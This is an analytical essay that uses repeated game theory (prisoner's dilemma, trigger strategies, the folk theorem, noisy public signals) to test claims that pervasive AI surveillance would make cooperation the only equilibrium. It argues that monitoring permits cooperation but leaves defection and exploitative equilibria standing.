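# Does pervasive AI monitoring make cooperation the only equilibrium, or one of many?

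## The claim and the game used to test it

Pervasive AI monitoring means that AI systems record and interpret nearly all relevant behaviour at low cost. Those monitored may be people in a street, firms in a market, states under a treaty or software agents making deals for their owners. Some technologists and writers on policy and economics expect such monitoring to bring far more cooperation, with fewer crimes, fewer broken promises and more agreements that hold. The theory of repeated games, which covers parties who meet repeatedly and can respond to what they saw earlier, offers a way to check that expectation. In that theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Monitoring might make cooperation the only equilibrium, or it might leave cooperation as one of many, in which case monitoring alone would not determine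 how the players behave.

### What the optimists expect

Larry Ellison, co-founder and chairman of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts in September 2024 that AI would analyze footage from car dashboards, front doors, security systems and police cameras, and that people would behave well because they were always being recorded. According to Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, he said police officers would be under constant supervision too, with AI reporting any problem "to the appropriate person". Ellison attached no probability to his prediction and made no exceptions. Within days, Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, gave a counterexample. A Miami-Dade police officer had used excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill while colleagues' body cameras were running. The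 cameras recorded the incident and the department suspended the officer, but the prospect of being recorded and suspended had not deterred him.

Flock Safety sells American police departments cameras that log the plate, make and colour of passing cars. Feder (2026), in *Flock CEO Wants Its Cameras in Every One of America’s 17,000 Cities*, reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, hopes for a country where crime is so hard to get away with "that people just choose not to do it". As evidence, Langley called San Francisco one of the safest cities in America since Flock's cameras and drones arrived, but he did not compare it with cities that lack them. Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime* mocks an earlier forecast, quoted from Forbes, that the cameras would eradicate almost all crime in the United States in less than ten years. A speaker from the Las Vegas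 police went further, telling the venture capital firm a16z, a Flock investor, that at some point it "becomes impossible to commit a crime".

The novelist and futurist David Brin made a more careful case in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to police headquarters. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, so an officer making an arrest knows that strangers are watching. Brin bases the low crime on early British experience, above all in King's Lynn, where crime in or near the covered zones fell, by his account, to one seventieth of its earlier level after sixty cameras went up. Both cities have low crime, and Brin argues for the open feed because it lets citizens hold the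 powerful to account. He rejects the idea that candour is always better than secrecy. Schneier, in *Privacy and Power*, calls this the mutual disclosure argument and does not accept it. Brin (2026) has since extended the argument to AI systems, which might keep one another honest through competition, as lawyers, businesses and scientists do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described what near-total monitoring by AI could look like in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity as it happens and relays anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, send a drone or a police unit, and as a last resort have the wearer arrested. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent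 of world output. Bostrom writes that "if the system works as advertised", many forms of crime could nearly disappear, and some good practices that now fail for lack of trust might grow. But he notes that some people would commit mass murder even if they were certain to get caught, so the system would have to intercept them because the threat of punishment wouldn't deter them. He also notes that a state that monitors everything within its borders can still have conflicts with other states, and that stronger domestic control could make those conflicts worse. He doesn't judge whether such a system would be good overall.

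A newer group of writers starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private bargains if bargaining were easy. It is usually hard because the parties must find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and economists call this effort transaction costs. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal AI agent for everyone that can negotiate, verify and monitor in a split second. For example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child could broadcast a price for diesel fumes on its street, and a delivery truck's agent would either pay or take another route. Ideally, enforcement would take a near-instant computation instead of a legal battle. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, calls the scheme "not a panacea". Courts must still back the contracts, and the agents could do little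 to stop somebody intent on releasing a pathogen.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, makes the same prediction more firmly, writing that AI "is collapsing" the costs of negotiating and enforcing agreements. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, likewise predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs, and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds AI adjudicators that could resolve disputes quickly and with verifiable neutrality. These are claims that more agreements will become feasible, and they leave open whether people will make and keep them.

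### The argument in five premises

None of these writers presents the reasoning as a proof. Stated in full, it has five premises, in which "defection" means any breach of the rule or agreement in question.

1. Somebody in a position to respond sees defection.
2. Whoever sees defection punishes it.
3. The prospect of punishment can therefore sustain cooperation.
4. No other equilibrium remains or, if others do, cooperation is the one that players reach.
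5. The cooperation that results is good.

Premises 1 through 3 are enough for anyone who, like Krier, expects only that more agreements will become workable. Ellison's forecast and the one from Las Vegas also require that general misconduct not be an equilibrium. If it were, a society might settle into it even with every camera running.

The evidence is strongest for premise 1. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes the technology for observation on an industrial scale as already in widespread use, and Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, reports that Flock has cameras in more than 5,000 American communities. Gioino also describes a case that shows detection can succeed without deterrence. After a shooting at Brown University killed two people in December 2025, the police in Providence had little more than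 a description of a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. They read its plate and traced the gunman to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week. The cameras had not deterred him, whether or not he knew about them.

Premise 2 tends to get less attention. Ellison's "appropriate person" has to want to act on the report, and the prediction doesn't explain why they would. Premise 5 depends on what the rule is. Firms that agree to keep prices high are also cooperating, and the police in Brin's closed-feed city may be looking for offences against "an established way of thought".

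### A prisoner's dilemma between two traders

Two traders, A and B, can each send the other a parcel. Sending costs the sender 1, and the contents are worth 3 to the receiver. If both send, each gets 2. If neither sends, each gets 0. If only one sends, the sender gets -1 and the other gets 3. Sending is cooperation and not sending is defection. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
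|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the traders meet only once and choose at the same time. If B sends, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B keeps back, A gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does, so defection dominates cooperation. The same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

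A camera in each packing room would let each trader learn for certain what the other did, but it would not change their incentives in a single round. They would find out only after both had chosen, with no later round in which to respond, and the payoffs would be the same. Monitoring can affect their choices only if it has consequences, such as a response in a later round or a change in the payoffs.

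Keeping a parcel back could bring a penalty from an enforcer, a party outside the game that receives the monitoring results and punishes. If the enforcer reliably takes more than 1 from anyone who keeps a parcel back, sending becomes the better choice whatever the other trader does. The traders are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument depends on what the enforcer sees and why it would punish. A game with an enforcer is also a more natural model for street crime, because the victim of a robbery has no choice that matches the robber's. A prisoner's dilemma fits trades, treaties and shared resources, where each side can let the other down.

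Krier describes agents that condition their actions on "shared signals and contracts" as reaching a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended move based on a common signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. A signal alone cannot make the traders cooperate in a single round, because a trader who is told to send the parcel still saves 1 by keeping it. The contracts have to do that by penalizing defection through escrow, reputation or a court.

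Visibility can also affect what players do in the next round. Game theorists call a single interaction the stage game. In a repeated game, players play the same stage game over many rounds, and their later choices can depend on what they observed earlier. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the everyday example of a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable buyer tomorrow.

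How much tomorrow matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. It also has a reading as the chance that play continues at all. A player who receives u₀ now, u₁ in the next round, u₂ in the one after that and so on values the whole stream at

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

A payoff of 2 in every round is therefore worth 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.9 and 2.5 if δ is 0.2. A trader who is offered 3 today and 0 in every later round instead should refuse if their discount factor is 0.9 and accept if it is 0.2.

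A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan, with a move for every history the player might observe. One example is to always defect. Another is tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move. In the trigger strategy, a player cooperates until a defection or a bad signal appears, then defects forever. The usual standard for equilibrium is stricter in repeated games than in single rounds. The strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the plan. This standard, called subgame perfection, excludes empty threats, which are punishments that a player would not want to carry out when the moment came, so premise 2 requires more than an announced intention to punish.

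### Existence, uniqueness and selection

People easily confuse the claim that cooperation is an equilibrium with the claims that it is the only equilibrium and that it is the one people reach. Driving on the left, for example, is an equilibrium because a lone driver who switches sides risks a crash. Driving on the right is an equilibrium for the same reason, so neither is the only one. Britain drives on the left and France on the right because of their different histories. Cameras on every road would catch drivers on the wrong side equally well in both countries, so they wouldn't determine which side a country drives on.

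Calling cooperation an equilibrium means only that it would hold up once everyone expected it. The foundation defines a cooperation mechanism in this sense, as infrastructure that makes mutually beneficial outcomes "game-theoretically stable". Uniqueness is a much stronger property. It is best defined by outcomes, because traders who play tit for tat and traders who play the trigger strategy will all send every parcel, and nobody watching the parcels could tell them apart. Cooperation is therefore unique if every equilibrium leads to it. If some equilibria don't, we still have to ask which equilibrium players actually reach, a question known as equilibrium selection. The folk theorem, which describes how many outcomes patient players can sustain, is the main reason to expect that question to arise.

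Existence, uniqueness and selection also require different evidence. Existence and uniqueness can be settled by proof, given a model, while selection has to be studied largely by observation, since it depends on what players expect of one another and how they learn. If San Francisco is as safe as Langley believes, we know which outcome one city reached, but not whether another equilibrium was possible under the same cameras.

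### What the monitoring reveals, and to whom

Under perfect monitoring every player sees every past action without error. Each trader knows, after each round, whether the other sent the parcel.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past actions. The traders might share a delivery log, for example, while the post sometimes loses parcels. An empty entry could then mean a defection or a lost parcel, but both traders know they see the same entry. Such noise is common in real systems. Flock's cameras in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked Feder for several days before he interviewed Langley, and police surrounded Feder and his wife on suspicion of car theft, though he had stolen nothing.

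Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others don't see. Here each trader runs an AI system that estimates what the other did, and neither knows what the other's system reported. A may be about to punish B for a suspected defection without B knowing that A suspects one. Better sensors can make each report more accurate without revealing it to the other trader.

These definitions all assume that the players learn the results of monitoring, but in much of the optimists' case the results go to an enforcer. Only Brin's open-feed city sends the pictures to everybody. Ellison's "appropriate person", Bostrom's monitoring stations and the police in Brin's closed-feed city are enforcers. When only an enforcer gets the findings, the players may know no more about one another than before. They can fear the penalty, but they cannot base their own conduct on defections they never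 see.

Results can also go to only one player, who then watches the other without being watched in return. An enforcer's system can end up being used this way. Gioino reports the arrest of a Florida police officer, Christopher Goodson, over more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car in his department's Flock account. Goodson was part of the department's enforcement, but in his dealings with his wife he was a player who had a record of her movements while she had none of his.

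All of this concerns watching a player's actions, which is different from reading the rule by which the player decides. A trader who has sent a hundred parcels on time might always send, might be playing the trigger strategy, or might plan to withhold the hundred-and-first. The other side can't tell which from a log of past shipments, however accurate. If the trader is a computer program that the other side can read and understand, the other side can tell before the first parcel leaves.

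## Why perfect monitoring permits cooperation without requiring it

Suppose traders A and B have perfect monitoring, so premise 1 of the optimists' argument holds, and they keep meeting with no known last round. Cooperation is then an equilibrium unless the traders are very impatient. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are some arrangements in which one trader exploits the other and both can see it.

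### How the trigger strategy sustains cooperation

Let both traders play the trigger strategy, under which one defection ends cooperation for good. As long as A keeps sending, A gets 2 in every round, a stream worth 2/(1 − δ). If A keeps a parcel back, A gets 3 in that round, B sees it, and A can get no more than 0 in any later round. Sending is therefore at least as good as defecting if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

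The threat must also be credible. After a defection, the plan is for both traders to withhold every parcel forever. A trader who sent one anyway would get -1 in that round instead of 0, and the other would go on defecting, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment alone. Longer departures need no separate check. By the single-deviation principle, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* applies to a similar dilemma, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when nobody can gain, after any history, by departing from the plan for one round and then returning to it.

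A discount factor of 1/3 is a low requirement. If δ is the chance that the traders meet again after each meeting, a δ of 1/3 means that they meet 1.5 times on average, and cooperation is still an equilibrium.

Below 1/3, no cleverer plan would help. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved an exact condition for a class of games that includes this one, and checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean. Permanent cooperation is possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, for every player,

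(1 − δ)G ≤ δv,

where G is what the player gains in one round by defecting while the others cooperate, and v is how much more the player gets per round when everybody cooperates than when everybody defects. For the traders G is 1 and v is 2, which gives 1/3 again. No plan does better because a trader can always get at least 0 by keeping parcels back, so no punishment can be worse than permanent defection.

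This condition doesn't depend on the number of players. Wolitzky (2022) points this out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder to support in larger groups under perfect monitoring. But he doubts that large groups ever have perfect monitoring. In his examples, which include village schools in Kenya and trade on eBay, he finds it hard to imagine everybody seeing what everybody else does. Pervasive AI monitoring would come much closer to that if its findings were open to all, and this is probably the best support repeated-game theory offers the optimists.

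### Why permanent defection survives

Now suppose that each trader plans to defect in every round, whatever has happened before. B will keep back every parcel whether or not A sends today, so A's choice today affects only today's payoff. Against a trader who keeps back, sending gives -1 and keeping back gives 0, so A does best to keep back in every round. The same is true of B. Because this reasoning doesn't depend on past play, it holds after every history, so permanent defection is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

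That proof doesn't depend on the discount factor or the quality of the monitoring. Suppose A sends one parcel as a gesture of good faith, and B learns of it with certainty. B still expects A to defect from then on, so sending a parcel in return would only lower B's payoff by 1. Each trader correctly expects the other to ignore such gestures.

In practice, B might take the parcel as a sign that A has changed plans. Revising expectations in this way can affect which equilibrium the traders end up in. But the definition of an equilibrium takes expectations as given, so permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

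The parcel result holds for any repeated game. If players pick one equilibrium of the single round and play it every time, regardless of the past, they are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach in *Discounted Repeated Games*. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, accordingly describe mutual defection as an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. So in this model the strong form of premise 4, that no other equilibrium remains, is false however good the cameras are. Ruling out permanent defection as an equilibrium requires changing something other than the accuracy of observation, such as the payoffs.

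Making the players more patient does not eliminate permanent defection as an equilibrium either. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor is below 1/2. At 1/2, many more equilibria appear at once, including the trigger strategy, but permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

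### Exploitation in full view

Some of the additional equilibria are very unequal. Under one plan, A sends in every round, while B sends in odd-numbered rounds and keeps back in even-numbered ones. If either departs from the plan, both defect forever. While both follow the plan, A's payoffs alternate between 2 and -1, and B's between 2 and 3.

B has little reason to deviate from the plan. When B keeps back, B already gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. When B sends, defecting would gain 1 but forfeit all later payoffs, so B prefers the plan at any discount factor above about 0.26.

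A is the one who might leave. A can gain 1 by keeping a parcel back in any round, whatever B does, so what matters is the value of the future that A would give up. That future is at its least attractive in a round when both send, because the next round is one in which A gets -1. From such a round onward the plan gives A

2 − δ + 2δ² − δ³ + … = (2 − δ)/(1 − δ²),

while defecting gives 3 now and 0 ever after. A stays with the plan if 2 − δ ≥ 3(1 − δ²), which rearranges to 3δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0 and holds when δ is at least (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. In the rounds when B keeps back, A needs only −1 + 2δ ≥ 0, a discount factor of 1/2. Oddly, then, A is most tempted to walk out in the rounds when B is behaving well.

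The plan is therefore an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9. Multiplying a stream's value by 1 − δ gives an average per round, which is easier to compare with the payoffs in the table. A's average is (2 − δ)/(1 + δ), or about 0.58, and B's is (2 + 3δ)/(1 + δ), or about 2.47. If both always sent, each would average 2.

A knows all this and can't do better alone, since the alternative is 0. Perfect monitoring helps keep A complying, because B will see the first parcel that A fails to send. A also sees everything B does. The outcome is unequal because of a shared expectation about who owes what to whom. An inspector who compared the footage with the plan would find no breach. The outcome is also efficient in the economist's sense, because no other feasible arrangement gives A more without giving B less.

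### The folk theorem

These examples illustrate the folk theorem, a general result that got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published it.

The first is the set of feasible payoffs, meaning all the averages players can reach by dividing their time among the outcomes of the stage game. The traders' feasible set is the four-sided region with corners at (2, 2), (-1, 3), (0, 0) and (3, -1), where A's payoff is listed first.

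The other idea is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The worst B can do to A is to keep back, and A's best response is to keep back too, so A's minmax payoff is 0, as is B's. No equilibrium can give a trader less, since either can guarantee at least 0 by keeping back in every round. Removing the negative payoffs leaves a region with corners at (0, 0), (0, 8/3), (2, 2) and (8/3, 0). This matches Wolitzky's general formula for prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs (0, 8/3) arise when A always sends and B sends in one round out of three. Over three rounds, A gets 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and B gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, an average of 8/3 per round.

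Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the version that covers the traders. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some stage-game equilibrium does, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough. The players follow a path that yields those payoffs, and after any departure they play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Friedman was explicitly concerned only with the weaker kind of equilibrium, without the requirement about every history, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

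Fudenberg and Maskin then replaced the stage-game equilibrium with the minmax payoff as the lower limit. In a two-player game, for any feasible payoffs strictly above both minmax payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that at every discount factor above it, a subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those average payoffs. With three or more players, the same holds if the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has as many dimensions as there are players, which roughly means that one player's payoff can be varied separately from everybody else's. They also let players use a public randomising device, such as a coin toss that everybody sees. Without one, the players may have to alternate between outcomes and may only be able to approximate the payoffs, though as closely as they like.

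The two lower limits are the same for the traders, because mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the worst outcome either can impose on the other. The limits differ in some other games. For example, firms that choose how much to produce can push a rival's profit below what it would earn in a one-off encounter, so they can sustain outcomes that Friedman's version doesn't cover.

Fudenberg and Maskin show with an example that the result can fail without the dimension condition. Three players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, at any discount factor. In any round, at least one player can get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 by deviating from the planned play, and the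 continuation cannot be worse than the worst equilibrium. If the worst equilibrium gave less than 1/4, that player would therefore gain by deviating. Because all three players always get the same payoff, the punishers cannot be rewarded without also rewarding the player they are punishing.

The traders can follow several very different paths of play in equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.9. On each path, they defect permanently after any departure from it.

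| Path of play | A's average at 0.9 | B's average at 0.9 | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always send | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| They take turns to send, A first | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1/3 |
| A always sends, B every other round | 0.58 | 2.47 | 0.77 |
| Only A sends for ten rounds, then both always send | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.896 |
| Neither ever sends | 0 | 0 | any |

In the first ten rounds of the fourth path, one trader keeps sending parcels and gets nothing back. Perfect monitoring of those rounds would not show that full cooperation starts in round eleven.

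Players can sustain very lopsided outcomes without being almost perfectly patient. Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found a critical discount factor above which players can sustain every efficient split that respects the minmax payoffs. For the traders, these splits include the extreme where B averages 8/3 and A averages zero.

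### Making a threat worth carrying out

Premise 2 requires that whoever sees a defection punishes it. In the oldest form of the folk theorem, the other players hold a defector to the minmax payoff forever. If this hurts them too, they may prefer not to punish, and a defector who foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. Later proofs had to overcome this problem.

One remedy is to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved that this works for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it fails when players do discount. The punisher gets -2 in each round of punishment while the culprit gets 0, so the punishment for failing to punish must be harsher than the original one, and the next must be harsher still. Players who discount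 care little about distant rounds, so each round added to a punishment makes it only slightly harsher than the last one did, and at some level no punishment is harsh enough.

Their own solution for two players is a temporary punishment. If either player departs from the original path, each holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the path. If anyone departs during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment has to be long enough to cancel what the culprit gained, but short enough that sitting through it and returning to the path is better than getting the minmax payoff forever. With more than two players, the others hold the culprit to the minmax payoff for a while and are then rewarded with a slightly higher payoff. The dimension condition guarantees that such a reward is available.

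The traders can use a milder version of the trigger strategy in the same spirit. After a defection both keep back for T rounds and then start sending again. A defector gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each of the next T rounds, so the threat deters if

1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

One round of punishment is enough if δ is at least 1/2, and two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.37. As the punishment gets longer, the minimum δ falls toward 1/3. Forgiveness therefore requires players to be more patient, though not by much.

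Tit for tat, perhaps the best-known strategy for this game, does less well because it is subgame-perfect for the traders only at a discount factor of exactly 1/3. If both traders play it and A defects once, B keeps back in the next round while A sends, then A keeps back while B sends, and they alternate forever. Above 1/3, B would rather overlook the first defection and continue mutual cooperation, so the threat to retaliate isn't credible. Below 1/3, A gains by defecting in the first place. In MIT OpenCourseWare's own example, tit for tat is also subgame-perfect at only one discount factor, though the value is different.

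Subgame perfection may still be too lenient a test. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk after a defection may agree to skip the punishment if it would hurt them both. This objection applies to the trigger strategy, since each trader loses 2 in every round of punishment and both would gain from returning to cooperation. Farrell and Maskin show that in many games the possibility of renegotiation strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain.

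The traders can address this by requiring a defector to make amends. For one round, the defector sends a parcel while the other trader withholds theirs, and then both cooperate again. A defector who refuses must make the same amends in the next round. The injured trader gets 3 in the round of amends, more than under cooperation, and so has no reason to waive it. The defector accepts if −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0, which again requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. The same discount factor is enough to deter the original defection. A single round of punishment therefore works as well as permanent defection would, and it leaves the punisher better off. However, punishments that benefit the punisher can also enforce outcomes other than cooperation, which is a separate problem.

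### What a known last round does

So far neither trader has known which round would be the last. Suppose instead that both know they will meet exactly 100 times. No later round follows round 100 in which to respond, so the traders face a single prisoner's dilemma and both keep back, whatever has happened before. In round 99 both know this and can do nothing to change it, so that round is also a single prisoner's dilemma and both keep back again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so permanent defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

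The argument works for any known number of rounds and any stage game with a single equilibrium, a general result that MIT OpenCourseWare states as a theorem. For the prisoner's dilemma, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) state in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* that defection by everyone in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, even under a weaker standard of equilibrium that allows threats players would not carry out.

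When the traders know which round is last, perfect monitoring thus coincides with a unique equilibrium outcome, but that outcome is mutual defection in every round. Each trader collects nothing, despite having a complete and accurate record of the other's defections. If they had cooperated for all 100 rounds, each would have collected 200 before discounting.

Two traders who have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again after each round meet ten times on average, a tenth as many times as the players in the 100-round game. Cooperation is still an equilibrium for them because another round is always possible. A supply contract with a fixed end date resembles the 100-round game, unless the parties expect to deal with each other again. Better cameras would not remove the effect of the fixed end date.

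Cooperation need not unravel if the stage game has several equilibria, because players can then make their choices in the last round depend on what came before. A two-round example from MIT OpenCourseWare has one equilibrium that gives each player 1, another that gives each 3, and a cooperative outcome that gives each 4 but from which either player could gain 1 by departing. The players cooperate in the first round, then play the better equilibrium if nobody departed and the worse one if somebody did. Departing would gain a player 1 in the first round but lose them 2 in the second, so both cooperate. The traders can't do this because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of their last round.

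Doubt about the other player can also restore cooperation. In work that Fudenberg and Maskin extend, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other isn't calculating and instead, for example, cooperates until the first defection and never again. A calculating player then has a reason to behave like that type for most of a long game. But the result depends largely on which type the theorist chooses. By varying the type, Fudenberg and Maskin recover approximately every payoff that the endless game allows, however small the type's probability. Doubt therefore offers a way out of the bad unique outcome, but it brings back the problem of many equilibria.

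Milchtaich and Weiss explore another route to cooperation, in which cooperating makes defection less and less attractive to the players. Late in the game, defection may no longer benefit a player, so the others can punish an early defection by ceasing to cooperate, which makes cooperation possible from the start. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that anecdotes and experiments suggest people cooperate in long games with a fixed end. The backward-induction argument is therefore a poor predictor of what people do, but it remains a sound objection to the claim that good observation is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

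### No probabilities in the theorem

The folk theorem doesn't guarantee that every payoff in the region can be sustained at a discount factor of 0.9, or at any other particular value, because the necessary discount factor depends on the payoffs. The theorem also comes in many versions. Rasmusen (1992) remarks that the claim that repeated games have many equilibrium outcomes is precise only once "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" are defined.

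The theorem does not give the probability of any equilibrium. Most outcomes in the traders' region are unequal or wasteful, but that is not evidence that such outcomes are common. Nor is the appeal of (2, 2) evidence that traders will find it. An optimist can accept every proof above and still hold the weaker form of premise 4, that cooperation is the equilibrium people reach, but that claim needs support from outside the theorem. Wolitzky gives a similar warning about his finding on large groups, which assumes that the players coordinate on the equilibrium they want. He cites Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who call this the problem of the "missing choreographer", and says he knows of no research on whether it gets harder in repeated games as groups grow.

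In an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, people often did not cooperate even though cooperation was an equilibrium. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with error-free observation and an 80 per cent chance of another round. The trigger strategy needed only a 35 per cent chance to sustain cooperation. When participants could not talk to the AI beforehand, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds.

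## What better signals do to the set of equilibria

So far, the traders have observed each other's moves without error. Real monitoring is imperfect, and one way to model the arrival of AI is to make a noisy signal more accurate. More accurate signals let players cooperate more fully, even when they are less patient. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and some exploitative arrangements work only when the signals are accurate enough.

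### An alarm that sometimes sounds by mistake

Suppose the parcels go to distant warehouses that report much later, so neither trader can directly check what the other did. An AI system watches both packing rooms and can sound an alarm that both traders hear. The alarm sounds with probability p if both traders send their parcels and with a higher probability q if either withholds one. The traders cooperate until the first alarm, then defect forever.

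Let V be the value of this plan to a trader before any alarm. The trader gets 2 now and keeps V for the next round only if the alarm stays silent, so

V = 2 + δ(1 − p)V, which gives V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

A trader who keeps back once gets 3 now, but the chance of silence falls to 1 − q. Sending is at least as good as keeping back if

2 + δ(1 − p)V ≥ 3 + δ(1 − q)V, or δ(q − p)V ≥ 1.

The left side of the last inequality is what the trader expects to lose from the higher risk of an alarm, and the right side is the gain from defecting. Substituting for V gives

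δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3p).

With an error-free alarm (p = 0, q = 1), the required patience is the familiar 1/3. With a crude alarm (p = 0.1, q = 0.9), it rises only to 0.4. If q is no more than one and a half times p, no amount of patience is enough.

Noise does more damage to the payoffs. Since neither trader defects while the plan lasts, every alarm that ends cooperation is false. The traders know this but must still defect after an alarm, because ignoring alarms would leave nothing to deter a real defection. With the crude alarm, the first false alarm comes after ten rounds on average, and at a discount factor of 0.9 each trader's payoff averages only about 1.05 per round. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, the average payoff is about 1.83.

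Much of that loss comes from overreaction. To deter a gain of 1, an alarm has to cost each trader 1/(q − p) in later payoffs, since defecting raises the chance of an alarm by q − p. While both cooperate, the alarm still sounds with probability p, so each loses at least p/(q − p) per round on average. The best they can get from mutual cooperation is therefore

2 − p/(q − p),

which is 1.875 for the crude alarm. At a discount factor of 0.9 they can reach it by tossing a weighted public coin after each alarm and abandoning cooperation only about 7 per cent of the time. More patience lets them soften the response further, but it does not raise the 1.875, because that limit depends only on the alarm.

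| Alarm | Lowest discount factor | Average at 0.9, defecting after any alarm | Best average from cooperation at 0.9 | Permanent defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.875 | 0 |
| p = 0.01, q = 0.99 | 0.34 | 1.83 | 1.99 | 0 |
| No errors | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column never changes, because permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the quality of the monitoring.

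### Why better signals add equilibria and remove none

Economists compare signals using an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had the first could imitate the second by adding random noise, without knowing what the players did. The traders could imitate their crude alarm by reversing each report of the accurate one with a probability of about 9.2 per cent. They would then hear a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and a true one 90 per cent of the time, as they do with the crude alarm.

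Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that when a public signal improves in this sense, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands and still includes every payoff it had before. The result concerns pure strategies, which are plans without deliberate randomising. *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) restates it as holding at any fixed discount factor. The intuition is that players can ignore extra information. If they could sustain an outcome with the crude alarm, they can sustain it with the accurate one by responding as though they still had the crude one.

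This bears on premise 4, the claim that no equilibrium other than cooperation remains. If permanent defection was an equilibrium under the old cameras, its payoffs are still equilibrium payoffs under the new ones. So improving a public signal cannot reduce several equilibrium payoffs to one, but it can add new ones. At a discount factor of 0.35, the traders' plan to cooperate until the first alarm is an equilibrium with the accurate alarm but not with the crude one, so the better alarm adds a cooperative equilibrium alongside permanent defection. Whether people are then more likely to reach the cooperative equilibrium is a separate, largely experimental question.

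The set can also expand downwards. *Information in Repeated Games* (2005), a short commentary on Kandori's paper, applies the theorem to a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms cannot see one another's output and must infer it from a market price that also depends on random demand. When demand becomes less noisy, the best symmetric equilibrium gets better for the firms, and the worst one, which serves as the punishment, gets worse. The traders' worst equilibrium already gives the minmax payoff of 0, so their set cannot expand downwards.

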